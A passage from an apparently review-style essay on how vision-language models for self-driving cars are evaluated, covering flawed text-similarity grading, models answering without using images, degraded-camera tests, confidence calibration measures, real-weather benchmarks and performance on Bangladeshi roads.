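The measure can give a higher score to an answer that would make the car hit a pedestrian than to one that would make it brake. Suppose the reference for the example street is "The car should slow down because a pedestrian is about to cross". The answer "The car should keep going because no pedestrian is about to cross" shares nine words with the reference, and both sentences have 12 words, so it scores 18/24, or 0.75. The answer "Brake now, someone is stepping out from behind the van" shares one word and scores 2/22, or 0.09.

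The DriveBench results show the same effect on a large scale. DriveLM was trained on answers in the same format as the references, and it scored 53.1 out of 100 on planning by ROUGE-L, compared with 6.5 for GPT-4o. The model grader scored GPT-4o higher, at 75.8 to DriveLM's 68.7. With black images, DriveLM still got 46.8 by ROUGE-L, more than twice any other model's score with clean images, because it had mostly learned how the answers are worded.

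A model grader can recognise that "brake" and "slow down" mean nearly the same thing. But DriveBench's grader judged answers from text alone, using the reference answer, a scoring guide and, for some tasks, the question and a description of the objects. For multiple-choice questions, 50 of the 100 points were for choosing the right option and 50 were for the explanation, including its clarity. An invented explanation can earn many of those points.

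In one published example, the question is what the car could do about an object at a given position in the rear-left camera's view, and the reference answer is to continue at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL-72B took the object for a stop sign, advised stopping and scored 43 points. With a black image, it guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary, advised slowing down or stopping, and scored 77. Both answers contradict the reference, but the answer given without the real image scored higher because it sounded careful.

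The grader's score also depended on the information it was given. One answer advised slowing down, although the reference answer was to keep going. It scored 86 when the grader had only the reference and the scoring guide. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and adding a description of the objects lowered it to 60.

*AutoDrive-QA* (Khalili and Smyth, 2025) addresses unreliable grading by converting open driving questions, including DriveLM's, into multiple choice, with a language model writing the wrong options. This makes marking objective, but it again lets a model gain marks without using the image by choosing the most common answer. The wrong options may also contain clues to the correct answer.

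### Image damage that models mention when asked

In DriveBench, models' answers rarely included a warning that the image was too degraded to judge unless the question mentioned the damage. When Xie and colleagues named the damage in the question, for example by asking about objects "in the snowy day", some answers stated that the image didn't allow a judgement. Accuracy on multiple-choice perception questions also fell, by 9 points in fog and 13 in the dark for GPT-4o, and by about 20 points on average for LLaVA-NeXT.

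Xie and colleagues conclude that the models were aware of the damage all along. The wording of the questions may also have affected accuracy. GPT-4o's accuracy fell 8.7 points when the question mentioned excess brightness, although brighter images alone had not lowered it. Adding "in the fog" to questions about clear images would show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the wording.

A second experiment, which asked the models directly what was wrong with the image, is more convincing. Qwen2-VL-7B identified the weather and lighting corruptions 77% of the time, LLaVA-1.5-13B 62%, and GPT-4o 57%. But the corruptions did not change LLaVA-1.5-13B's answers to the perception questions, which were all still "going ahead".

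This matters in a vehicle because nobody tells the model about glare on the front camera while the car is moving. If the model sends the same confident sentence whether or not the edge of the van is visible, the planner gets no signal to slow down. A designer could have the vehicle prompt the model about image quality at regular intervals. Xie and colleagues tried a version of this in the conference edition of their paper, using a VLM to identify the damage and choose a program to repair the image before a separate network detected the objects in it. One detector's score on damaged images rose from 30.6 to 35.4, compared with 51.7 on clean images, so repair recovered less than a quarter of the loss.

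### Guessing or resilience

A steady score on damaged images can also mean that the model has learned to cope with them, since large models train on enormous numbers of pictures, many of them dark or blurred. In one DriveBench example, GPT-4o correctly identified a bus and a pedestrian in a darkened scene. The text-only run helps to distinguish this from guessing, because a model that uses the dark image should keep its score on dark images but score lower when the image is black. The table gives accuracy on the perception choices. In the "frames lost" setting, some of the images are black.

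| Model | Clean | Dark | Frames lost | All images black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 60.0% | 29.5% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 59.0% | 56.0% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 63.5% | 51.5% | 59.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

Qwen2-VL-72B appears resilient, while the smaller model appears to be guessing. The larger model's score of 23.5% on black images is below random guessing and far below the 50% that a constant reply would earn. The model probably chose no option in many cases, which is the right response to a black image. The low score shows that it responds differently when the image is missing, but it could still be relying on learned answer patterns whenever the image shows a street, even a dark one.

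A better control applies the same damage, such as darkening, to two scenes with different correct answers. If the model says "turning left" for a car that turns left and "going ahead" for one that goes straight, it is getting information from the darkened images, because a habitual reply can be right about only one of the two.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) describes a check for individual questions that compares a model's responses with and without the image. An unchanged response suggests that the model may not have used the image, but doesn't prove it, since the model may have detected a pedestrian that it would also have guessed was there.

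### Tests on newer models

DriveBench tested older models, and the evidence on their successors is less direct. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the images from six general and medical benchmarks and tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy on average. This figure isn't adjusted for chance. On a four-option test where a model scores 60% with images, random guessing would keep 42% of that score. Still, these were some of the strongest models of late 2025, and they often described the missing images in confident detail.

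How the evaluator removes the image affects the score. Asadi and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 scored lower when it was told that there was no image and asked to guess than when the prompt left this out. A text-only baseline that uses an instruction to guess can therefore make a benchmark look sounder than it is.

They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On the held-out test, it beat every large model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. On WaymoQA, fine-tuning lifted a small model slightly above GPT-5.2. Repeating that training without the images would show how much of the gain came from the phrasing of the questions.

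Models don't always score well without images. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026), six open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, scored only about 1–9% on a general benchmark without them. Scores depend heavily on how the questions are written, and driving questions may be poorly written. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), a report on a driving model, criticises existing benchmarks because many of their reference answers "cannot be inferred from the visual input alone", so a model can only get those questions right by guessing.

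For driving, the closest test on recent models removes only part of the evidence. In *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision–Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Nguyen, Chowdhury and Das (2026) ask each question twice, once with the camera views and moments needed to answer it and once with something essential missing, so that the right response is to abstain. On the example street, a model might need two frames to tell whether the pedestrian is moving towards the lane. With only one, it could locate the pedestrian perfectly and still have no basis for an answer.

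Without extra training, the best model answered 67.3% of the questions correctly when it had the evidence. But it met the full standard on only 21.6% of the 2,830 matched questions. That standard required it to answer correctly with the evidence, abstain without it, and mark every relevant region in the images. The low figure partly reflects the difficulty of drawing accurate boxes, so the model didn't necessarily guess on all the rest. Fine-tuning raised Gemma-4-12B to 63.3%, nearly three times its earlier result. Models can evidently learn to abstain, but if the versions without the evidence usually contain fewer images, a model could learn to count images instead of judging the evidence.

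In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) found signs that some of five recent models still make some use of damaged images.

### Checks for a hazard benchmark

The easiest check is to publish the main score alongside the text-only score and the score for always giving the most common answer. Designers can also screen individual questions. *DRScaffold* (2026), which concerns visual reasoning in general, has two models attempt each question without the image and flags it only if both are right. Two models guessing at random on a four-option question would both be right one time in 16, so the filter discards few good questions by accident.

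Answers have to be balanced within each type of scene as well as across the whole test. A test may have as many safe scenes as dangerous ones, but if every question that mentions a parked van comes with a pedestrian, a model can answer from the word "van" without using the image. Half of the van scenes should have nobody behind the van.

A stricter test uses paired scenes, which are identical except that a pedestrian is present in only one, and gives credit only if the model is right about both. A model that always warns of a pedestrian gets 50% of the individual questions right but none of the pairs, and random guessing gets 25% of the pairs right. A simulator can produce such pairs exactly, while removing a person from a real photograph may leave traces that a model could detect.

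The test also needs an "I cannot tell" option, with scoring that makes it worth using. Suppose a right answer earns one point, "I cannot tell" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses k points. If a model has probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) points on average, so the model should answer only when p is greater than k/(1 + k). If wrong answers lose no points, as in AUTOPILOT-VQA, guessing always scores better on average than "I cannot tell". If they lose three points, the model should answer only when p is greater than 75%.

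If only answers given without enough evidence were penalized, a model could avoid every penalty by always abstaining. Nguyen and colleagues therefore report two error rates, one for answering without enough evidence and one for abstaining despite having enough. Their method withholds undamaged images, while *ObsDriveBench* (2026) uses recordings made in real bad weather to test whether models can correctly identify what is observable.

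The option to answer "I cannot tell" suits some hazard questions better than others. If glare completely hides the edge of a van, the model should give that answer when asked whether someone is standing there. But when asked what the driver should do, it should say to slow down, because the driver can't see past the van.

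## How degraded images change hazard verdicts and confidence

Glare, fog, rain or the car's own movement usually spoils only part of a camera image, and the model still gives an answer. On the example street, the damage could change a correct "hazard" to "no hazard". DriveBench showed that average scores can hold steady as images get worse, but an average doesn't show which verdicts changed, in which direction, or how confident the model was.

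### Flipped verdicts

In *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection*, Richards (2026) studied changes in hazard verdicts using CLIP, a much simpler model than a driving VLM. CLIP converts images and sentences into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that all have the same length. OpenAI trained it on captioned images so that an image and a sentence that match get similar embeddings.

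Richards wrote six descriptions of hazardous scenes, including "a pedestrian crossing the road", and five of harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". The hazard score of an image is the gap between its best match in each group:

Λ(x) = max⟨f(x), g(h)⟩ − max⟨f(x), g(n)⟩

Here f(x) is the embedding of image x, and g(h) and g(n) are the embeddings of a hazardous description h and a harmless description n. The angle brackets stand for similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Each maximum is the image's similarity to the closest description in that group. A positive score counts as "hazard" and a negative score as "no hazard".

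The table applies this to the example street with invented similarities.

| Image | Best hazardous match | Best harmless match | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.262 | 0.254 | +0.008 | Hazard |
| Motion blur | 0.241 | 0.246 | −0.005 | No hazard |
| Heavy JPEG compression | 0.242 | 0.234 | +0.008 | Hazard |

Suppose a blurred image and a compressed image each have an embedding 0.3 away from the clean image's embedding. Richards calls this distance the embedding drift, and the change in the score the margin drift. Blur changes the score by 0.013 and flips the verdict, but compression lowers both similarities equally, so the score doesn't change.

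An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and the score depends on movement in only one direction, from the harmless description towards the hazardous one. Movement in any other direction changes the embedding but not the score. The starting point matters too. A clean score of +0.008 needs only a small push to turn negative, while a score of +0.05 would survive the same blur. Embedding drift does set a limit on how far the score can move:

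margin drift ≤ L × embedding drift

L is the distance between the embeddings of the best-matching hazardous and harmless descriptions. The limit is loose. Richards puts L between 0.70 and 1.10, depending on the descriptions, but the largest score changes in the experiment were only about 0.05 to 0.07 times the embedding drift. The derivation also assumes that the best matches stay the same, and motion blur changed the best hazardous match in 69% of images. A weaker limit holds even when the matches change, with L defined as the largest distance between any hazardous and any harmless description.

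Richards applied seven corruptions, at five strengths each, to 2,000 images from BDD100K, a public collection of driving footage. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that images whose embeddings moved further always had larger changes in score.

| Corruption | Verdicts flipped | To "no hazard" | To "hazard" | Rank correlation of the two drifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 24.2% | 20.1% | 4.2% | 0.46 |
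| Occlusion (part of the image masked) | 17.8% | 2.5% | 15.3% | 0.27 |
| Gaussian blur | 16.2% | 13.5% | 2.7% | 0.59 |
| Low light | 15.4% | 12.0% | 3.4% | 0.55 |
| Fog | 10.8% | 5.1% | 5.8% | 0.35 |
| JPEG compression | 10.8% | 10.2% | 0.7% | 0.71 |
| Downsampling | 5.9% | 4.1% | 1.8% | 0.62 |

Fog and JPEG compression flipped the same share of verdicts, but nearly all the compression flips removed a warning, while the fog flips added and removed warnings about equally often. Motion blur also mostly removed warnings, and occlusion mostly added them, perhaps because a masked patch looks like something blocking the road. A benchmark that reports only the total share of flipped verdicts would not show these differences.

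The study has no true hazard labels, so what Richards calls "false positives" and "false negatives" are changes from CLIP's verdict on the clean image, which may itself have been wrong. If CLIP had called a clear road hazardous, a flip to "no hazard" corrects a mistake. The percentages are shares of all images, so they also depend on how many clean images CLIP called hazardous, which the paper doesn't report.

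The ranking of the corruptions partly reflects the strengths that Richards chose. Motion blur ranged from 3 to 25 pixels and occlusion from 5% to 60% of the image, and those ranges are not necessarily equally severe. CLIP also compresses the whole image into one embedding and compares it with eleven fixed sentences, while a driving VLM keeps separate tokens for different parts of the image and can use several frames, so the flip rates probably won't carry over to a model like Alpamayo. The geometry behind the flip rates is more general, and it is a good reason to measure changes in the decision directly instead of inferring them from changes inside the model.

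### Three measures of confidence

A flipped verdict does less harm if the model's confidence also drops. Three common measures of confidence work differently and can give conflicting results.

Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and compares the average confidence in each group with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy − average confidence|

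The Brier score averages a squared error over all answers, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A model whose confidence carries no information about whether its answers are right gets 50%, and one that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones gets 100%. Higher AUROC is better, as are lower ECE and Brier scores.

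The table shows three invented models that each answer six of ten questions correctly. All measures range from 0 to 100.

| Invented model | Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | 0 | 24.0 | 50 |
| B | 90% on right answers, 70% on wrong ones | 34 | 20.2 | 100 |
| C | 90% on every answer | 30 | 33.0 | 50 |

Model B's ECE comes from two groups of answers. Six have 90% confidence and are all right, a gap of 10 points, and four have 70% confidence and are all wrong, a gap of 70 points. The weighted average is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 70 = 34 points. B has the worst ECE of the three models, but it would be the most useful in a car because an 80% confidence threshold would catch all four mistakes. Model A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores can't be used to tell which four answers are wrong.

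### Five models under glare, fog, blur and a dirty lens

Mammen and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, applied these measures to five models. They chose models with at most 10 billion parameters to limit the computing power needed for deployment. Three are general-purpose models (Qwen3.5-9B, Gemma4-E4B and LLaVA-OneVision-7B), and two are driving models (DriveFusionQA-4B and Alpamayo 1.5).

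The models answered four sets of questions. DrivingVQA takes its multiple-choice questions from French driving theory tests. NuScenes-QA-mini has questions about objects in multi-camera scenes from Boston and Singapore, such as how many there are and what they are doing, and GPT-4 judges the free-text answers. STRIDE-QA Bench requires numerical estimates, and a distance counts as correct if it is within 25% of the true value, a heading if it is within 10 degrees. Open Spatial Reasoning has just 50 questions about three-dimensional layout.

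Four formulas produce the degraded images. Glare adds a round spot at a random place, bright enough to turn its central pixels white. Fog mixes in a patchy white haze at 40% to 80% opacity. Motion blur averages 15 to 34 neighbouring pixels in a horizontal line, and lens occlusion replaces two to four elliptical areas of the image with a heavily blurred copy. The table compares percentages for clean images and images with glare.

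| Model (clean → glare) | DrivingVQA accuracy | NuScenes-QA-mini accuracy | NuScenes-QA-mini ECE | NuScenes-QA-mini AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8 → 56.4 | 42.1 → 29.5 | 49.5 → 63.4 | 67.0 → 60.0 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2 → 54.7 | 38.0 → 29.8 | 54.7 → 63.3 | 63.5 → 55.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8 → 52.8 | 44.5 → 37.2 | 29.5 → 40.4 | 64.7 → 52.1 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 45.5 → 45.0 | 50.0 → 45.1 | 19.1 → 21.9 | 51.7 → 55.2 |
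| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4 → 50.9 | 35.3 → 36.4 | 23.8 → 22.0 | 61.6 → 54.9 |

Under glare, Qwen3.5-9B lost 30% of its correct answers on the questions about objects, an effect that an evaluator using only the theory-test questions would miss. The most likely explanation is that a model can often answer a theory question from the rules of the road, while counting cars requires seeing them. The study did not run the models on black images, which could have confirmed this. Guessing would also earn 25% to 50% on questions with two to four options and one correct answer, so the models may have had little accuracy above chance to lose on DrivingVQA.

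The glare is placed at random and often misses the object in question, so the average drop in these figures understates the effect of glare that covers the pedestrian. But the method adds glare to every image, apparently including every camera view of a scene, whereas a low sun affects only the cameras that face it. A fairer test for the example street would put the glare on the edge of the van in the front camera's view and leave the other views clear.

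Qwen3.5-9B's confidence hardly changed when its accuracy fell. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, Qwen3.5-9B's average confidence on NuScenes-QA-mini was about 92% with clean images and 93% with glare, while its accuracy fell from 42% to 30%. The reported Brier scores, 47.5 and 60.0, are consistent with these estimates. On the same assumption, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's average confidence would have risen from about 74% to 78% as its accuracy fell by seven points. A vehicle that slowed down only when either model's average confidence dropped would get no warning.

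A model can also keep its accuracy while its uncertainty becomes less predictive of its errors. Under glare, DriveFusionQA-4B gained a point of accuracy and its ECE improved slightly, but its AUROC fell from 61.6 to 54.9, most of the way to chance. Reporting only accuracy and ECE would make the model look robust. Under lens occlusion, LLaVA-OneVision-7B kept its accuracy (44.5% and 44.7%) while its AUROC fell from 64.7 to 60.2. Alpamayo 1.5's accuracy fell from 50.0% to 43.6% under lens occlusion, but its AUROC rose from 51.7 to 60.5.

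On DrivingVQA, Mammen and colleagues single out Gemma4-E4B, whose AUROC fell from 55.1 to 49.6 under motion blur while its accuracy fell by only two points. This example is weaker than it looks because no model scored above 57.3 on DrivingVQA in any condition, so even with clean images, confidence barely separated correct answers from incorrect ones. With 1,000 questions, about half answered correctly, chance alone moves an AUROC near 50 by almost two points in either direction.

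The AUROC figures also assess a different quantity from ECE and the Brier score, which use the model's own probabilities. AUROC here uses a separate uncertainty score from *VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026). The score combines the spread of the model's probabilities over possible answers with an estimate of how much the image reduces that spread, so a confident answer based on wording alone should look uncertain. Park and colleagues note that the best settings for the score vary between datasets and between examples. A low AUROC can therefore mean that the model's uncertainty is uninformative or that the settings don't suit the questions.

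The other two question sets add little. Accuracy on STRIDE-QA Bench never reached 20%, and Gemma4-E4B's rise from 13.1% to 16.7% under blur is unlikely to be a real benefit of blur. On Open Spatial Reasoning, Qwen3.5-9B went from 42% to 50% under glare, a difference of four questions out of 50. Alpamayo 1.5 scored 28.9% on the clean images, which is impossible with 50 questions, so some of its answers apparently weren't counted.

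No type of corruption was consistently the worst. Glare lowered Qwen3.5-9B's score on NuScenes-QA-mini by 12.6 points, while motion blur lowered it by less than one, although motion blur caused the most flips in CLIP. Lens occlusion and motion blur hurt Alpamayo 1.5 more than glare did. A deployer has to run these tests on the model that will go into the car, because one model's weaknesses are a poor guide to another's.

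### Highlighting the evidence as a repair

A repair at inference time changes how a trained model processes an input, without further training. Mammen and colleagues tried one such repair, Visual Evidence Augmentation (VEA), which Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Seeing but Not Believing*. VEA is based on the idea that a model often gives weight internally to the right part of an image but still answers wrongly, so making that part stand out may help.

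VEA first needs a one-time search for suitable layers. Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token contributes to the next step of processing. Using about 100 images in which people have marked the evidence, VEA finds the 10% of layers whose attention best matches the marked regions. For each new image, it averages the attention from those layers, removes isolated spikes, smooths the result into a mask, and darkens the rest of the image:

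new brightness = (α + (1 − α) × e) × old brightness

Here e is the mask value at a pixel, from 0 to 1, and α is 0.5. A pixel with e = 1 keeps its brightness, and one with e = 0 loses half of it. The model then answers the question using the altered image.

In the original tests, eight models answered questions about documents and text in photographs, and VEA raised their exact-match accuracy by 5.7 points on average. With 30% of the image patches masked, it added 25.8 points, though Liu and colleagues tested this on only one model and one dataset. The method is well suited to reading a word on a sign, because the evidence is in one place and the rest of the picture rarely matters.

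On driving questions, VEA raised accuracy in 60 of the 100 combinations of model, question set and image condition that Mammen and colleagues report, lowered it in 34 and left it unchanged in six. It recovered 5.4 of the 12.6 points that Qwen3.5-9B lost under glare on NuScenes-QA-mini, but it lowered LLaVA-OneVision-7B's accuracy on that question set in all five conditions, by up to four points. With VEA, Alpamayo 1.5 gained about seven points on DrivingVQA but lost accuracy on STRIDE-QA Bench in every condition. Mammen and colleagues attribute those losses to questions about motion, which they say highlighting can't help with.

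Alpamayo 1.5's gains on DrivingVQA also came with worse confidence on all three measures. A repair that makes a model correct more often but makes its errors harder to detect could make a car less safe, depending on what else in the vehicle checks the model's answers.

The gains may have other explanations. The DrivingVQA run with VEA allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, compared with 128 in the main experiments. If the unmodified models were held to the shorter limit, some of the gain may come from longer answers being able to finish. For Alpamayo 1.5, a separate version of the method took attention from layers 0, 2, 4 and 13 of 36. Liu and colleagues found that the first layer in their models spreads its attention almost evenly over the image and that useful focus appears much later. If the same is true of Alpamayo, its mask may highlight very little, and the improvement may have another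 cause. Darkening the image with a random mask, under the same answer limit, would be a simple control.

When glare keeps the camera from capturing a pedestrian's outline, the mask can't restore it, because VEA calculates the mask from the damaged image. If the attention settles on the bright spot, the method darkens the rest of the street. VEA usually takes under a second, but it can take up to three seconds for DriveFusionQA-4B on STRIDE-QA Bench, and the car in the example has about one second to begin braking.

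### Tests in real weather

Degrading images artificially is easy and lets an evaluator compare the same scene with and without the damage, but the results may not resemble what cameras record in bad weather. In *XWOD*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) consider the datasets that researchers commonly use for weather tests too small and not realistic enough. They also cite a US Federal Highway Administration estimate that weather plays a part in about 745,000 crashes and 3,800 deaths a year.

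Vision-language models apparently recognise bad weather more reliably than they detect accidents. In *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models for Traffic Scene Understanding in Inclement Winter Weather*, Awad, Kosireddy and colleagues (2026) tested models on 509 dashcam-style clips, with and without snow and with and without hazardous events. The models detected winter weather with 97% to 99% accuracy, but accidents with only 51% to 79% accuracy. If clips with and without an event were about equally common, the weakest model did little better than chance. Responses were generally better at five frames per second than at one, which is consistent with what Bhat and colleagues found for crash clips.

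*ObsDriveBench* contains more than 13,000 questions about recordings with synchronized cameras, lidar and radar, many of them made in fog, rain, sleet and snow. Models receive the lidar and radar data as top-down images of the scene. Three of the question types are about risk: choosing a cautious action, identifying the risky object or region, and judging whether a trajectory is safe.

| Model | Cautious action | Risky object or region | Safety of a trajectory |
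|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 99.6% | 56.8% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5 | 92.2% | 53.3% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.8% | 68.3% | 72.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 99.8% | 60.1% | 79.2% |

The paper interprets this as a paradox, in which models detect the need for caution without identifying the danger. A simpler reading is that the most cautious option is nearly always scored as correct. In that case, a score of 99.6% doesn't show that Alpamayo 1.5 detected the fog, and the test would need scenes where slowing down is the wrong choice. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results also call for some caution because it helped write the questions, although people checked them afterwards.

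The effect of weather itself is less clear than the paper's summary suggests. The paper breaks down scores by weather only for questions about how well a given sensor can observe an object. On these questions, GPT-5 scored 39.6% in normal weather, 53.6% in sleet and 37.8% in fog, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly better in fog than in normal weather. Recordings from different days show different streets and traffic, so some of these differences may not be due to visibility. One row of the breakdown also repeats Alpamayo's figures under another model's name, apparently by mistake.

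The clearest weather effect comes from a model the researchers trained themselves. After training only on normal weather, it scored 65.4% on these questions in normal weather but 38.4% in sleet and 37.1% in snow. After further training on bad-weather recordings, it scored between 63% and 68% in every condition. Both versions were scored on the same test, so differences in traffic between the recordings can't explain the improvement. Some of it could still come simply from more training, because the score in normal weather also rose by 2.5 points.

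Adding lidar and radar images to the camera image helped Qwen2.5-VL-7B somewhat, raising its average from 44.4% to 48.9% on spatial questions and from 65.9% to 67.5% on risk questions. In a separate set of real recordings, lidar raised the same model's accuracy from 64.2% to 73.0% at night and from 55.9% to 62.9% in rain. These results have no comparison in clear daytime conditions, so lidar may make the questions easier in any weather. DriveLMM-o1, a driving model trained only on camera images, gained nothing from lidar at night or in rain. A VLM needs suitable training to benefit from an additional sensor, even one that can detect a pedestrian through glare.

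### How well synthetic damage predicts real failures

Many corruption tests for driving VLMs still damage images artificially. *Unstructured Scene Benchmark (USB)* (Zheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) applies 20 kinds of corruption to scenes with six camera views and tests seven open models. It gives more weight to planning questions, based on expert rankings. It adds rain and fog to the images after they are taken, and Mammen and colleagues follow its method.

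The best direct evidence on whether synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy for real ones comes from segmentation models, which assign every pixel to a class such as road or person, rather than from vision-language models. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) measured each model's performance on images with 15 synthetic corruptions and on real photographs taken in bad weather and at night. They then calculated how closely the two sets of results agreed across models.

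| Synthetic damage | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in on average. That seems reasonable for choosing between models, but less so for approving one. A correlation shows that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the other, but not that their performance drops by the same amount on both, which is what a deployer needs to know. Part of the correlation may also come from some models being better at everything, since the comparison doesn't subtract their performance on clear images.

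A synthetic corruption's name may not indicate which real condition it best represents. Synthetic frost predicted performance in real fog much better than synthetic fog did. Brightness was also a poor match for night, but this is less surprising because the standard brightness corruption makes images lighter. A good "fog" score in a corruption benchmark is therefore weak evidence of good performance in real fog, at least for segmentation models, and nobody has shown that driving VLMs behave differently.

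*ObsDriveBench* includes one small comparison between a weather-trained VLM and the model it started from, using only camera images. In DriveBench's synthetic rain, the trained model scored 0.3 to 1.4 points higher on all four tasks. In real rain it scored lower, at 54.3% compared with 55.9%. The two tests use different questions and the differences are small, but an evaluator with only the synthetic test would have concluded that the training helped in rain.

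None of these comparisons covers glare, the problem on the example street. *Evidence-Grounded Trustworthy Multimodal Reasoning and Evaluation Benchmark in Complex Urban Scenes* (2026) collects real images in seven conditions, from sandstorms to dawn, but has no category for glare either. The synthetic glare in Mammen and colleagues' study only adds light. A camera facing a low sun often shortens its exposure, which darkens everything else, including a person standing in the shadow of a van. Reflections inside the lens can also add streaks and spots far from the sun. An evaluator could test the difference by parking a van on a closed street, placing a dummy pedestrian behind it and recording the scene as the sun goes down. The evaluator could then ask the same model the same question about the real glare and about synthetic glare added to the clear recording.

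## Unfamiliar roads, rare hazards and misleading inputs

A model can also fail on a clear image. The street may be in a country its training data barely covers, the hazard may be something no training label describes, or a false statement in the prompt may contradict what the camera shows. Corruption tests cover none of these problems, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

### Bangladeshi roads

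On a Bangladeshi road, a pedestrian might step out from behind a bus into a mix of rickshaws, motorcycles and three-wheeled taxis, often with no clear lanes. In *BD-HazardVLM*, Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on 500 images of such roads. For each image, the model outputs whether there is a major hazard, which of 12 categories the main hazard belongs to, the timing of the risk (immediate, latent, both or none), its severity, and one or more defensive actions from a fixed list. A latent hazard is one that may become dangerous later, such as a pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle.

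Since 89.0% of the images contain a hazard, always answering "yes" when asked whether one is present would be right 89.0% of the time. The models did about as well, scoring 88.0% to 89.2%. The table covers the harder questions and, where the paper's figures allow it, includes the score for always giving the same answer.

| Measure | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B | MiniCPM-V-4.6 | One repeated answer |
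|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main hazard correct | 38.2% | 35.0% | 27.6% | 41.0% ("rickshaw or easybike") |
| Timing correct | 9.2% | 12.4% | 1.6% | 80.8% ("latent") |
| Severity correct | 58.8% | 61.2% | 49.8% | – |
| High-severity cases found | 5.2% | 0.0% | 22.4% | – |
| All actions correct | 1.6% | 0.4% | 1.0% | – |
| Average overlap of actions | 22.0% | 25.8% | 29.9% | – |

No model identified the main hazard more accurately than a baseline that always answers "rickshaw or easybike" (an easybike is a battery-powered three-wheeler). Qwen2.5-VL-7B came closest, mainly because it gave that same answer for 426 of the 500 images. InternVL3-8B made a more dangerous error when rating severity. It had the best overall accuracy but recognised none of the 58 high-severity cases, because it rated most scenes medium.

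Action overlap is the number of actions on both the model's list and the annotators' list, divided by the number of distinct actions across the two lists. If the annotators chose "slow down", "prepare to brake" and "monitor occlusion" and the model chose only the first two, the overlap is 67%. The models often gave general advice, such as slowing down or preparing to brake, and left out the action specific to the scene, such as watching the edge of a bus or not overtaking.

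The timing scores probably depend more on the question than on the models' ability to anticipate danger. Random guessing among four options would get 25%, so a score of 1.6% means that MiniCPM-V-4.6 consistently used the labels differently from the annotators. It answered "both", which the annotators never used, for 283 images and "immediate" for the other 217. The right answer can also depend on the car's speed, which a single frame doesn't show. The pedestrian behind the van is an immediate risk at 38 km/h but a latent one at walking pace. One person labelled each image and others reviewed the labels, so there is no measure of how often two people would independently agree.

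Al Maruf and colleagues also judged that 64.8% of the images might lead a model to describe things that aren't there, and that 57.0% might lead it to assume Western features such as zebra crossings or marked lanes. The models flagged at most 1.8% of either kind. Nobody checked their full answers for invented objects, so these low rates don't show that the models invented crossings. A model may also have replied "no" because it took the question as asking whether its own answer was wrong.

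The study shows that these three models do badly on these questions, but it can't show that they fail because the roads are in Bangladesh. Testing that would require the same questions about roads in another country, such as Germany, with answers labelled by the same people. The study also used compressed versions of two of the models, which may have lowered the scores.

### Training in one place and testing in another

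Researchers could test the effect of geography more cleanly by training one copy of a model on recordings from city A and another on recordings from city B, then testing both copies in both cities. If the copy trained in A scores 20 points lower in B, B may be harder, but if the copy trained in B does well there, the difference comes from training.

*AutoTrust* (Xing, Hua and colleagues, 2024) provides a rough version of this comparison. Its benchmark combines questions about scenes from six countries, and three of the models tested had trained on DriveLM, which was recorded in the United States and Singapore. DriveLM-Agent's accuracy fell from 68.5% on DriveLM questions to 53.0% on questions about Japanese scenes, and DriveLM-Challenge's fell from 62.8% to 33.7%. The third model, EM-VLM4AD, rose from 20.0% to 25.3% but did badly on both sets. Two general models without that training, LLaVA-v1.6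 and GPT-4o-mini, lost only four and seven points. The two large losses suggest that training on DriveLM helped less with scenes from elsewhere, but the style of the questions changed along with the country, and a model that had learned DriveLM's phrasing would show the same drop on new questions about the same streets.

A newer benchmark, *GeoDrive-Bench* (2026), tests region-specific reasoning in driving. This is useful because some knowledge doesn't transfer between regions, even when the model perceives everything correctly. For example, a model can identify a hand signal without knowing what it means to local drivers.

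### Hazards that no label describes

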